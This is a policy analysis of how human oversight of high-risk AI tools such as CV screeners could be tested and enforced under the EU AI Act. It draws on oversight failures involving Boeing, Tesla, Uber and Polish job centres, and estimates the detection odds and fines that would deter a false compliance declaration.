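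A firm can measure its catch rate precisely and still not know whether its oversight is good enough. If the tool gives bad scores to 5% of the retailer's 600 applicants, or 30 people, and recruiters catch 80% of them, six bad scores get through. If the tool gives bad scores to 20% of applicants, the same recruiters let 24 through. Even 80% may be a demanding target, since the experienced radiologists and the doctors in the experiments described earlier did far worse when the AI was wrong. A firm that knows those results might set its target at 50%, and Article 14 doesn't clearly forbid that.

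### From the test room to the client's office

All these intervals account only for chance in which recruiters and which errors ended up in the test. They don't account for differences between the test and ordinary work, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. If recruiters at one friendly client caught 900 errors in 1,000 independent judgements, the interval would shrink to about 88% to 92%, but it would describe only that workplace. The retailer's recruiters, who have 48 seconds per application, might catch half as many errors.

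Oversight is likely to look better in the test than in daily use. The participants know they are being watched and may guess that some scores are wrong. They spend ten hours on the task, while the retailer's staff will spend months on it and may see very few obvious errors in that time. The participants also have no manager pressing them to fill a vacancy quickly. The firm will tend to recruit them from customers willing to spare staff, which are probably the customers that take oversight seriously.

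The applications can also differ from those used in the test. A tool tested on CVs for office jobs may make different mistakes on warehouse workers' CVs, which are often shorter and give a recruiter less information to check the score against.

The provider can address most of this. It can run the test under the worst conditions it reasonably foresees, giving recruiters one day to review 600 applications. If they still catch most of the errors, the result should also hold at employers with lighter workloads. If they don't, the provider can repeat the test with fewer applications per day and state in the instructions the highest workload at which recruiters caught most of the errors. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from a German technology association that sells consulting on the subject, expected the standard to cover the competence overseers need and how the instructions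 describe it. A test should then use people with only that level of competence.

The provider can also spread the test over several clients. Workplaces vary, as recruiters do, so 18 recruiters from six companies are better evidence about a seventh company than 18 from the same office. If the catch rate is 90% at five companies and 40% at the sixth, what went wrong at the sixth matters more than the average.

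The result may not last, especially if the company behind the underlying model changes it without giving the firm enough detail to judge whether the old test still applies. Repeating a small part of the test after every update, say ten planted errors with ten recruiters, would probably reveal a collapse in oversight, but it wouldn't prove that oversight still works.

The test most relevant to the retailer's applicants would be one that the retailer runs itself. Before the tool goes live, the retailer could use something like AESIA's forced error mode to plant errors among its own vacancies and see whether its recruiters notice them. But the Lyon firm will already have signed its declaration by then, and Article 26 doesn't expressly require the retailer to run such a test or to tell anyone the result.

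## Claims of human oversight that were later checked

Outsiders sometimes find out how well people controlled an automated system in ordinary use, usually because of a crash or a lawsuit. In most of the cases below, an organisation claimed that people could or did control its system, and someone else later examined the claim. None of the cases involved a declaration under the AI Act, and the first didn't involve AI.

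### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted this assumption and certified the aircraft.

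Two crews who faced this fault lost control of their aircraft, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents and took part in both foreign investigations, then examined the assumption. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), explains why the assumption failed.

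Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded when MCAS pushed the nose down, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this. On the real flights, the same fault also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The crews had to find one problem among several alarms, and they "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", said NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt. The Lyon firm would make a similar mistake if it tested recruiters on one bad score at a time, with no vacancy to fill and no queue of other applications.

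Boeing may not have broken any clear rule by testing this way. According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), the FAA's guidance allowed such assumptions without clearly explaining how to consider several alerts at once. An outside assessor who carefully followed the guidance could have accepted the same test.

Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so the FAA's acceptance of the assumption was less independent than it appeared.

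Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and Boeing redesigned MCAS. According to Air101 (2019), the redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, cannot operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and can operate only once unless the problem has been completely resolved. Pilots also got new training, but the redesign mostly reduced reliance on their reactions. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including better methods for validating assumptions about how pilots respond.

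### Tesla's supervised drivers

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets the federal safety standards, much as the Lyon firm will sign its own declaration. No authority approves the car before sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards. When Tesla released Autopilot in 2015, none of the federal standards specified how a car should keep its driver attentive, so Tesla didn't have to certify anything about oversight.

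Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, and the company classifies it as driver assistance that requires the driver's direct supervision. According to AgriNews (2023), Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made bold promises about the system but also cautioned that drivers still had to pay attention. The claim that people were in control rested largely on that instruction and on reminders in the car.

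NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021. For *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), its investigators reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489, because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
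- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, in which Tesla recommended against using the system.

Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes the driver had at least five seconds to brake or steer and did neither. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did so much of the driving, and required so little of drivers, that they came to overestimate what it could do. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also covers foreseeable misuse, and telling drivers to pay attention evidently didn't prevent it here.

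These figures show that Autopilot's design failed to keep some drivers attentive, a pattern NHTSA found across every Tesla model. They can't show how often drivers stop paying attention, because NHTSA counted crashes, not journeys. They also don't show whether drivers crash more often with Autopilot than without it.

In December 2023 Tesla used a software update to recall all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add more warnings, according to Electrek (2024). Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings would temporarily lose automatic steering.

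Four months later, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same kinds in updated cars, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began with the old and updated software.

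By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the recall update in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure would look like strong evidence of compliance, but it doesn't measure whether drivers watch the road.

Tesla had sold cars with Autopilot for about eight years before the recall, including the 28 months of the investigation. NHTSA began checking the Cybercab much sooner. Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, having certified them itself. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), of the technical data behind the certification. The audit covers, among other things, how far Tesla relied on its own decisions that certain standards didn't apply. An AI provider can avoid Article 14 in a similar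 way, by deciding under Article 6(3) that its system isn't high-risk.

### Testing the safeguards without waiting for a crash

For *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested driver monitoring in 14 systems from nine manufacturers. Its engineers covered the monitoring camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In hands-free cars, the driver also held a foam block the size of a phone. Under these conditions, the automation should not start, or the car should warn the driver if it is already on.

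The IIHS also timed the warnings. To pass, a system had to begin two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds of the driver losing focus, and add a third kind or begin slowing the car within 20 seconds. If the driver still didn't respond, the system had to begin slowing the car within 35 seconds, call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive.

| | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
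|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Overall rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

The best system overall, Lexus Teammate, began its alerts after 4 seconds and started slowing the car after 16 seconds. Another Lexus system in the same model took no emergency action when the driver ignored repeated warnings. The IIHS rated both Tesla systems poor overall, although it tested software from before the recall.

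The IIHS set its own criteria, so a poor rating doesn't mean that a manufacturer broke the law or made a false statement. The engineers also measured how cars responded to a distracted driver, not whether drivers became less distracted. This evidence still has an advantage over crash investigations, because the IIHS didn't pick these cars after something had gone wrong. It also shows that an outsider can turn at least part of "the driver stays in control" into measurable tests. Good safeguards were available, since at least one system did well in each category, although none did well in all of them.

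In January 2026 the IIHS ratings table still showed only these 14 systems. That June, IIHS vice president Jessica Jermakian said the institute's data showed no safety benefit from technology such as lane centring, according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*.

### Approval before sale in Europe

A national authority must approve a car before it can be sold in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, but the comparison is useful because someone outside the company examines a claim about human supervision before customers rely on it.

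In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must stay attentive and remain fully responsible. Tesla supplied its own published safety statistics during the approval process. Reuters showed the statistics to 11 traffic-safety researchers, and ten were critical, according to *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

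NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that the authority denied Tesla had misled it. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. A regulator can receive poor statistics without relying on them, but outsiders can't easily judge how much it relied on them without seeing the rest of the file.

According to emails that Reuters obtained, Tesla also pressed the authority to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). This pressure doesn't prove that the authority gave in. The bill was nearly 50 times the maximum of €7,500 that the Commission allowed for a notified body's review of an AI system's documentation. A car is far more complicated than a CV tool, but a serious examination of how a person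 and a machine work together may well cost more than the Commission assumed.

The original approval let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which meant 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. In November the authority approved Tesla's request to cut the margin to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. A month later the authority reported no incidents that had required its intervention, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026).

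That is mildly encouraging, but it comes from the authority that granted the approval and covers less than eight months in one small country. It also doesn't measure whether drivers pay attention, since they could look at their phones every day without causing an incident that reaches the regulator.

Other EU countries now have to decide how much to rely on the Dutch assessment. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that approval for the whole EU would rest on a single national approval. Member states may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). If they approve the system, any mistake the Dutch assessor made about drivers would affect all 27 countries. The vote also gives the other countries a chance to find such a mistake.

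### Decisions about drivers, jobseekers and applicants

Claims of human oversight can be harder to check in an office than in a car or aircraft, which records its speed and when someone used the controls. Office reviewers may leave no record except a decision that matches the computer's.

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in the Netherlands after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that trained staff made the decisions. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in March 2021.

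The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the same claim in April 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or how they had weighed the evidence against the drivers, and that their intervention appeared to be little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to give drivers information about the automated decisions. Later that year a court made the company pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying.

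The appeal judges asked Uber for evidence, and it didn't provide enough. They didn't watch Uber's staff at work or measure how many errors the staff caught. The first court had accepted a description of the process, which is roughly what an assessor gets from the Lyon firm's oversight chapter. If Uber's reviewers had recorded their reasons in each case, the company might have won.

Poland is a rare case in which every decision could be counted. In 2014 its job centres began using a computer-based interview of 24 questions to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third were offered very little. The government presented the software as a support tool because a clerk could change the result.

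The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights organisation, obtained the official statistics and found that clerks had changed about 0.6% of profiles. Researchers pointed to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

The low override rate alone doesn't prove that oversight was weak. The profiles may nearly always have been right, or clerks could have steered the results through the answers they entered instead of overriding them. But the software judged a person's prospects from a short list of questions, so it is hard to believe that it misjudged fewer than one person in a hundred. An override rate is informative only if we also know which decisions were wrong.

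The Polish government abolished its profiling system in 2019 because the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled the year before that regulating the profiling required a statute, not a ministerial order. The ruling did not require anyone to establish whether the clerks' oversight worked.

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, lets employers use human oversight to avoid a bias audit. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's narrow interpretation, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgement.

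An employer can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters supposedly weigh everything for themselves, and it doesn't have to tell anybody. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The investigators couldn't tell from outside whether each of the 373 employers without a published audit had broken the law, hadn't used such tools, or had decided that its recruiters had enough discretion.

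The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, though they didn't prove violations. A few borderline cases can't explain a gap that large, which suggests that a clean inspection result can depend heavily on who inspects.

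### When the overseers did their job

The best counterexample is the child welfare office in Allegheny County that Green treated as an exception. Its staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a computer-generated risk score. For some time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of the scores. This was in effect an accidental version of the planted-error test, on real cases and with experienced staff who didn't know about the fault.

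In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with what the staff had done. They report that staff missed some mistakes but were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The Polish figures couldn't show this kind of selective disagreement.

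It probably helped that the staff in Allegheny County could form a view without the score, using the caller's account and the family's records, and that they had to make a decision about each call. A driver using Autopilot, by contrast, may have nothing to do for an hour. A recruiter with time to read the CV is in a similar position to the staff, unlike the retailer's recruiter with 48 seconds.

Some of the car systems are weaker counterexamples. Four of the 14 met all the IIHS's requirements for attention reminders, and General Motors' Super Cruise met all the requirements for emergencies. These results confirm that the safeguards worked on a test track, which is only part of the claim that drivers stay in control.

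### Why the known cases are mostly failures

Five of the cases above went badly, but they don't show that most claims of human oversight are false, because people mostly investigate oversight after something has gone wrong.

Suppose 1,000 organisations claim that people effectively oversee their systems, and 900 of the claims are true. If each false claim has a 20% chance of being publicly exposed, 20 of the 100 false claims will be. Confirming a true claim is dull and rarely makes news, so suppose only 1% of the true claims, or 9, are publicly confirmed. Anyone collecting the known cases will find 29, of which 69% are false, although only 10% of all the claims are false.

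After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing defended itself partly by saying that it had followed the safety practices that had produced trustworthy aircraft for years, and the FAA said the same (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The defence has some force, since pilots on other aircraft do cope with most faults, and nobody writes a report when they do. But that record is less reassuring about a new function that works differently from the old ones, and every high-risk AI system will be fairly new.

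The bias can also run the other way, because some failures never become known. In April 2025 a Tesla left a motorway in Missouri and hit a guardrail. The driver died. The police reported that the car had gone off the road, and the local press didn't mention driver assistance. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, Tesla's report to NHTSA recorded that the driver-assistance system was on, but the company blacked out the account of what happened. A journalist found the connection more than a year later by matching the two records. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report further cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The system didn't necessarily cause any of these crashes, and the blacked-out records make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it did.

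Hidden failures are probably much more common in hiring. When recruiters miss a bad score, nothing visibly goes wrong, and the applicant gets a standard rejection email. The applicant can't know that the tool took 13 points off for parental leave, so there may be no complaint to investigate.

Evidence that doesn't start from an accident or a lawsuit is therefore more useful here. The IIHS tested cars that hadn't crashed, Panoptykon had figures for a whole national system, and the New York students checked employers nobody had accused. Although these sources don't give a failure rate for oversight, none of them found it working well consistently, which makes it hard to dismiss the failures as a few rare exceptions.

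Panoptykon could count the changes only because the Polish software recorded each one and a public body had to release the totals. The Lyon firm is private, and its tool may not even log whether a recruiter opened a CV.

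## Whether a false declaration would be found and punished

A market surveillance authority can demand the Lyon firm's file, inspect its office and fine it, even if the firm has published nothing. But the authority needs a reason to investigate this CV tool rather than another product on the market, and weak oversight rarely provides one.

### What might draw an authority's attention

Suppose the firm has declared its tool compliant, although recruiters at most of its customers accept bad scores without noticing they are bad. An official can start with a desk review of the declaration and the instructions for use, which are both in the EU database. The official would probably notice if the tool had no way to reject a score, but would not learn from these documents that nobody presses its override button.

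Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination in hiring can count. If poor oversight of a medical device injures a patient, somebody will probably look into the cause. But neither the firm nor the employer will know there is an incident to report if the CV tool takes 13 points off for parental leave and no recruiter objects.

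Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the authority. Job applicants will have some information to support a complaint, because the employer must tell them that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and they can ask it to explain the tool's role in a decision that seriously affects them. But each applicant sees only her own decision, so a parent may learn that she scored 61 without learning that forty other parents lost the same 13 points she did.

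The employer knows more but has little reason to report a problem, because saying that its recruiters missed bad scores would invite questions about its own duties under Article 26. The provider's employees may be a better source. An engineer in Lyon might know that the firm planned a trial with recruiters and then cancelled it. A whistleblower brought MORSECORP's false cybersecurity score to the US government's attention, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

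National equality bodies are probably the most likely to notice a pattern, since they can compare complaints from many applicants. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act, they now have to request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must give them what they need and, if necessary, obtain it from the provider or the employer without undue delay. If the documents don't settle whether discrimination took place, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws, but a slow or understaffed authority could still delay them.

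### Why exempted systems stay in the register

Providers must also register in the database any systems they have exempted from the high-risk rules under Article 6(3). In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending this requirement. Niestadt reports that the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA supported the change, while the consumer organisation BEUC, the data protection authorities and a European doctors' committee opposed it. Civil society groups wrote to the legislators in February 2026 asking them to restore the requirement. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, broadly supported the proposal but didn't want a provider's decision to exempt a system to stay purely internal.

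The saving on registration would have been small. The Commission expected its changes to the Act to save companies up to €429.5 million a year. Niestadt lists three savings, none of them for registration, that add up to €429.25 million at the top of their ranges. That seems to leave about €250,000 a year for everything else in the proposal, including registration.

The legislators kept the requirement because registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", according to the European Union's recitals. An exempted system has no declaration or CE marking, and its provider doesn't have to report serious incidents, so an authority might never learn that the system exists without the registration entry. Once it knows about the system, the authority can ask for the provider's written assessment and, if it disagrees, order the provider to meet the high-risk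 requirements. It can also impose a fine if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid those requirements.

The legislators made the register harder to search. They removed both the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where an exempted system is on sale. Without that list, an inspector in Madrid won't be able to tell from the entries alone which systems are sold in Spain.

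### When weak oversight would show

Once an authority decides to investigate, it can demand the technical documentation and the provider's training, validation and testing data. The Act lets it demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has either exhausted the tests and audits possible with the data and documentation or found them insufficient. This restriction hardly matters for human oversight, because the code can show that an override button works, but not that a recruiter with 48 seconds per application will press it.

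EU market surveillance law also lets authorities obtain products under a cover identity and examine them, a less obvious power that may be more useful. An inspector could pose as a small employer and subscribe to the CV tool, much as the American investigators posed as manufacturers to get the Energy Star label. The authority could then hire recruiters, plant some bad scores and count how many the recruiters catch.

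| Step | What the authority sees | Would weak oversight show? |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Declaration and instructions | Only if a measure is obviously missing |
| Incident report or complaint | Usually a single case, after the harm | Sometimes in medicine, rarely in hiring |
| Technical documentation | The provider's reasoning and any test results | Possibly, if there are no tests or they went badly |
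| Logs | The events that the tool records | Only if they include overrides and somebody knows which scores were wrong |
| Source code | How the software works | Hardly ever |
| Test with planted errors | What recruiters do | Yes, if the test is large enough |

The authority is likely to find clear evidence only at the last and most expensive step. It could close the case much earlier because the file is complete and the button works. The two reviews of New York's hiring law suggest that the result may depend heavily on who investigates.

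If the authority concludes that the tool presents a risk and breaks the Act, it orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within at most 15 working days. The firm can add a sentence to the instructions in that time, but it can hardly rebuild the ranking page and test it on recruiters, so it will be tempted to add only the sentence. If the firm does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the tool in its own country and notify the other member states. The rest of the EU must then do the same unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months.

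### Who would do the checking

Many countries were slow to decide who would use these powers, and in June 2026 the position was clear in only nine member states, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Spain has a specialised agency, AESIA. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gave the job to the national cybersecurity agency, which may be good at finding software weaknesses but has no obvious experience of how recruiters assess CVs.

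Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for these authorities' staff and budgets. Member states must report on both to the Commission every two years and say whether they are adequate. The Act also requires the staff to understand subjects including AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Psychology and the study of how people work with machines are not on the list, so an authority could meet the requirement without employing anyone able to design a test of oversight.

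Authorities responsible for other products aren't well resourced either. In *European product act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Ashton quotes the Commission calling market surveillance "insufficient". In 2024 authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants, up from 82 the year before. That is roughly 46,000 products across the EU, from cosmetics to boilers. Most of those checks would also take much less time than spending ten hours with each of 18 recruiters.

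Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office has taken over sole supervision of two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. This group excludes regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. LinkedIn is such a platform, so the AI Office would probably supervise an AI system that ranks candidates within it. The Lyon firm would stay under its national authority, provided it builds its tool on somebody else's model.

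The AI Office can enter and seal business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works. It can also appoint outside experts, who could include psychologists. The amendments provide for adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the law doesn't guarantee any particular sum. The AI Office can recover its supervision costs from companies found to have broken the rules.

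This division of work suits human oversight poorly. The AI Office supervises an employer only if the employer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. If a retailer's recruiters overlook faulty scores in a tool from a big AI company, the AI Office investigates the tool's design and a national authority investigates the recruiters' workload. Each could reasonably blame the part it doesn't supervise. The amendments require them to cooperate, and a national authority that suspects the provider can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, and recruiters can keep using the tool in the meantime.

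Under the recitals, checks on systems inside large platforms start instead with the risk assessments and independent audits that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards. But if the platform didn't assess whether recruiters catch bad scores, the official who reads its assessment may not think to check.

### What a provider risks

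A provider whose system fails the oversight requirement can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. A provider that gives an authority incorrect or misleading answers can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, and the lower amount again applies to smaller companies.

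The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders. For a company that takes in €365 million a year, that would be up to €50,000 a day. The AI Office loses its power to fine five years after a breach or, if the breach is continuing, five years after it ends.

For a provider that cares only about money, a false declaration pays if the probability of detection is below the break-even point,

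*p* = money saved / penalty.

If a large company saves €300,000 by skipping proper oversight work and expects a €15 million fine if caught, it breaks even when the probability of being caught is 2%. Authorities rarely impose the maximum, though. With a €1 million fine, only a probability above 30% would deter the company. These figures are illustrative, since no authority has yet fined anyone over human oversight under the Act.

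The limits on fines change the result completely for smaller companies. The table assumes the same €300,000 saving and the highest fine the law allows.

| Annual turnover | Highest possible fine | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| €4 million (small firm) | €120,000 | None: the saving exceeds the fine |
| €40 million (medium-sized firm) | €1.2 million | 25% |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €3 million | 10% |
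| €400 million (large company) | €15 million | 2% |
| €2 billion (large company) | €60 million | 0.5% |

If the Lyon firm has a turnover of €4 million, the largest possible fine for poor oversight is less than €300,000, so a firm that saved that much would come out ahead even if it was certain to be caught. The firm might save much less. If it skipped only a €20,000 trial with recruiters, it would break even at about a 17% chance of being caught. The legislators had good reasons to spare small firms from ruinous fines, but the cost of a proper trial doesn't fall in proportion to turnover.

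The probability of a fine could easily be lower than any of these percentages, because several steps must all succeed. Suppose an authority examines 5% of CV tools each year and runs a real test with recruiters on one in five of those. Suppose also that the test reveals weak oversight 70% of the time, and half of those cases end in a fine. The yearly probability is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35%. Over five years it reaches about 1.7%, which wouldn't deter even the company that faces a €15 million fine.

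If the authority tested every tool it examined, the five-year probability would rise to about 8% without any more inspections. The number of inspections is therefore a poor measure of deterrence if most of them review only the paperwork.

Negotiation can reduce the expected fine further. Under the new Article 75b, a company under investigation can offer the AI Office commitments to comply. If the AI Office accepts them, it makes them binding and can close the case without a finding against the company. This may get a bad ranking page fixed sooner than a long dispute would. But a company that expects to settle this way has less reason to spend money on oversight beforehand.

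### Costs other than the fine

For a small firm, losing customers may be worse than the fine. Suppose the Lyon firm has to withdraw its tool for four months and loses €500,000 in sales and cancelled contracts, plus €100,000 in legal fees. With the maximum fine of €120,000, being caught would cost it €720,000. The probability of being caught at which skipping the €20,000 trial breaks even then falls from 17% to about 3%.

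The risk to a company's reputation deters false declarations only if customers hear about the problem and care. The AI Office must publish its decisions on fines and commitments with the company's name, so employers could find out. Some would stop using the tool to avoid facing discrimination claims themselves. Others may have been happy with a tool that cleared 600 applications for a recruiter in a day, and would wait until it was available again.

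Liability adds only a limited deterrent. New EU rules on defective products apply from 9 December 2026 and cover software, but they provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a missed job interview. A rejected applicant would normally sue the employer under discrimination law. The employer might then try to recover its losses from the Lyon firm, if their contract allows it and the employer can show that the design was at fault.

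### Providers who don't know they are wrong

This arithmetic assumes that the provider knows its declaration is false. The product manager in Lyon more likely believes that the oversight measures work and therefore puts the probability of a penalty close to zero, so doubling the fine wouldn't change the decision.

Fines can still encourage a careless provider to check. A day's test with ten recruiters might reveal that they miss most of the errors, and a manager who worries about a penalty has more reason to run one. The Act lets authorities consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine, so they could treat a firm that ran an honest test and misread the result more leniently than one that never ran any. It would help if authorities asked for test results first, because checking whether a firm has them takes minutes, while checking whether its recruiters can oversee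 the tool takes longer.

A provider that tried hard to comply but misunderstood the law needs clear guidance more than a fine. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and now also on the duties of employers and other deployers. The European Union's amendments also require the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring products after sale by 2 September 2027. If the template included records of how often users override the system and results from a small planted-error test repeated after each update, authorities could inspect these before anyone complained. The template would have been binding under the original Act, but it will now be voluntary.

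### What the European Product Act would change

The Commission also wants to strengthen inspections across all products. Its planned European Product Act would revise the EU's general rules on market surveillance, conformity assessment and standards. Many of the AI Act's enforcement powers come from these rules, so changing them could affect AI too.

The draft that journalists obtained in September 2026 is mainly about cheap imports. *Online shopping shake-up* (Tanti, 2026) reports that every imported product would need a company based in the EU to take legal responsibility for it. Online marketplaces would have to verify that a product has a digital passport or another record of who is responsible for it, remove illegal products and keep them from reappearing. A marketplace that failed to do so could itself be liable in some circumstances.

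Importers would also pay a fee towards the cost of inspections, at a lower rate for bulk shipments than for single parcels. Customs officers would get new digital tools to spot non-compliant goods, according to Kroet (2026), in *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*. Ashton reports that officers checked only 82 of every million imports in 2024, down from 203 in 2022.

Most of this would do little for human oversight, because software isn't shipped in parcels and a provider outside the EU must already appoint a representative inside it before selling a high-risk system. The move towards centralised enforcement, which Euronews' *EU Commission eyes major import overhaul* (2026) lists among the draft's main points, is more relevant. Orgalim has suggested that a new EU surveillance authority could check business products, which would include the CV tool. But an authority set up to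 deal with dangerous toys and chargers would need quite different staff to test recruiters.

New rules also may not be the main thing missing. The European Economic and Social Committee concluded in an April 2026 evaluation, which Ashton cites, that the problems with market surveillance lie in enforcement, not in the regulation itself. The Commission scheduled its own evaluation of the current rules for the last quarter of 2026, after the planned date of the proposal to replace them.

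That date was 6 October. According to the law firm MAAK Law, the Commission has proposed the part on standardisation, but it isn't clear whether the Commission has published the part on surveillance. Either way, Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on the text, which often takes more than a year. The first declarations for hiring tools, due from December 2027, will therefore probably fall under the current surveillance rules.
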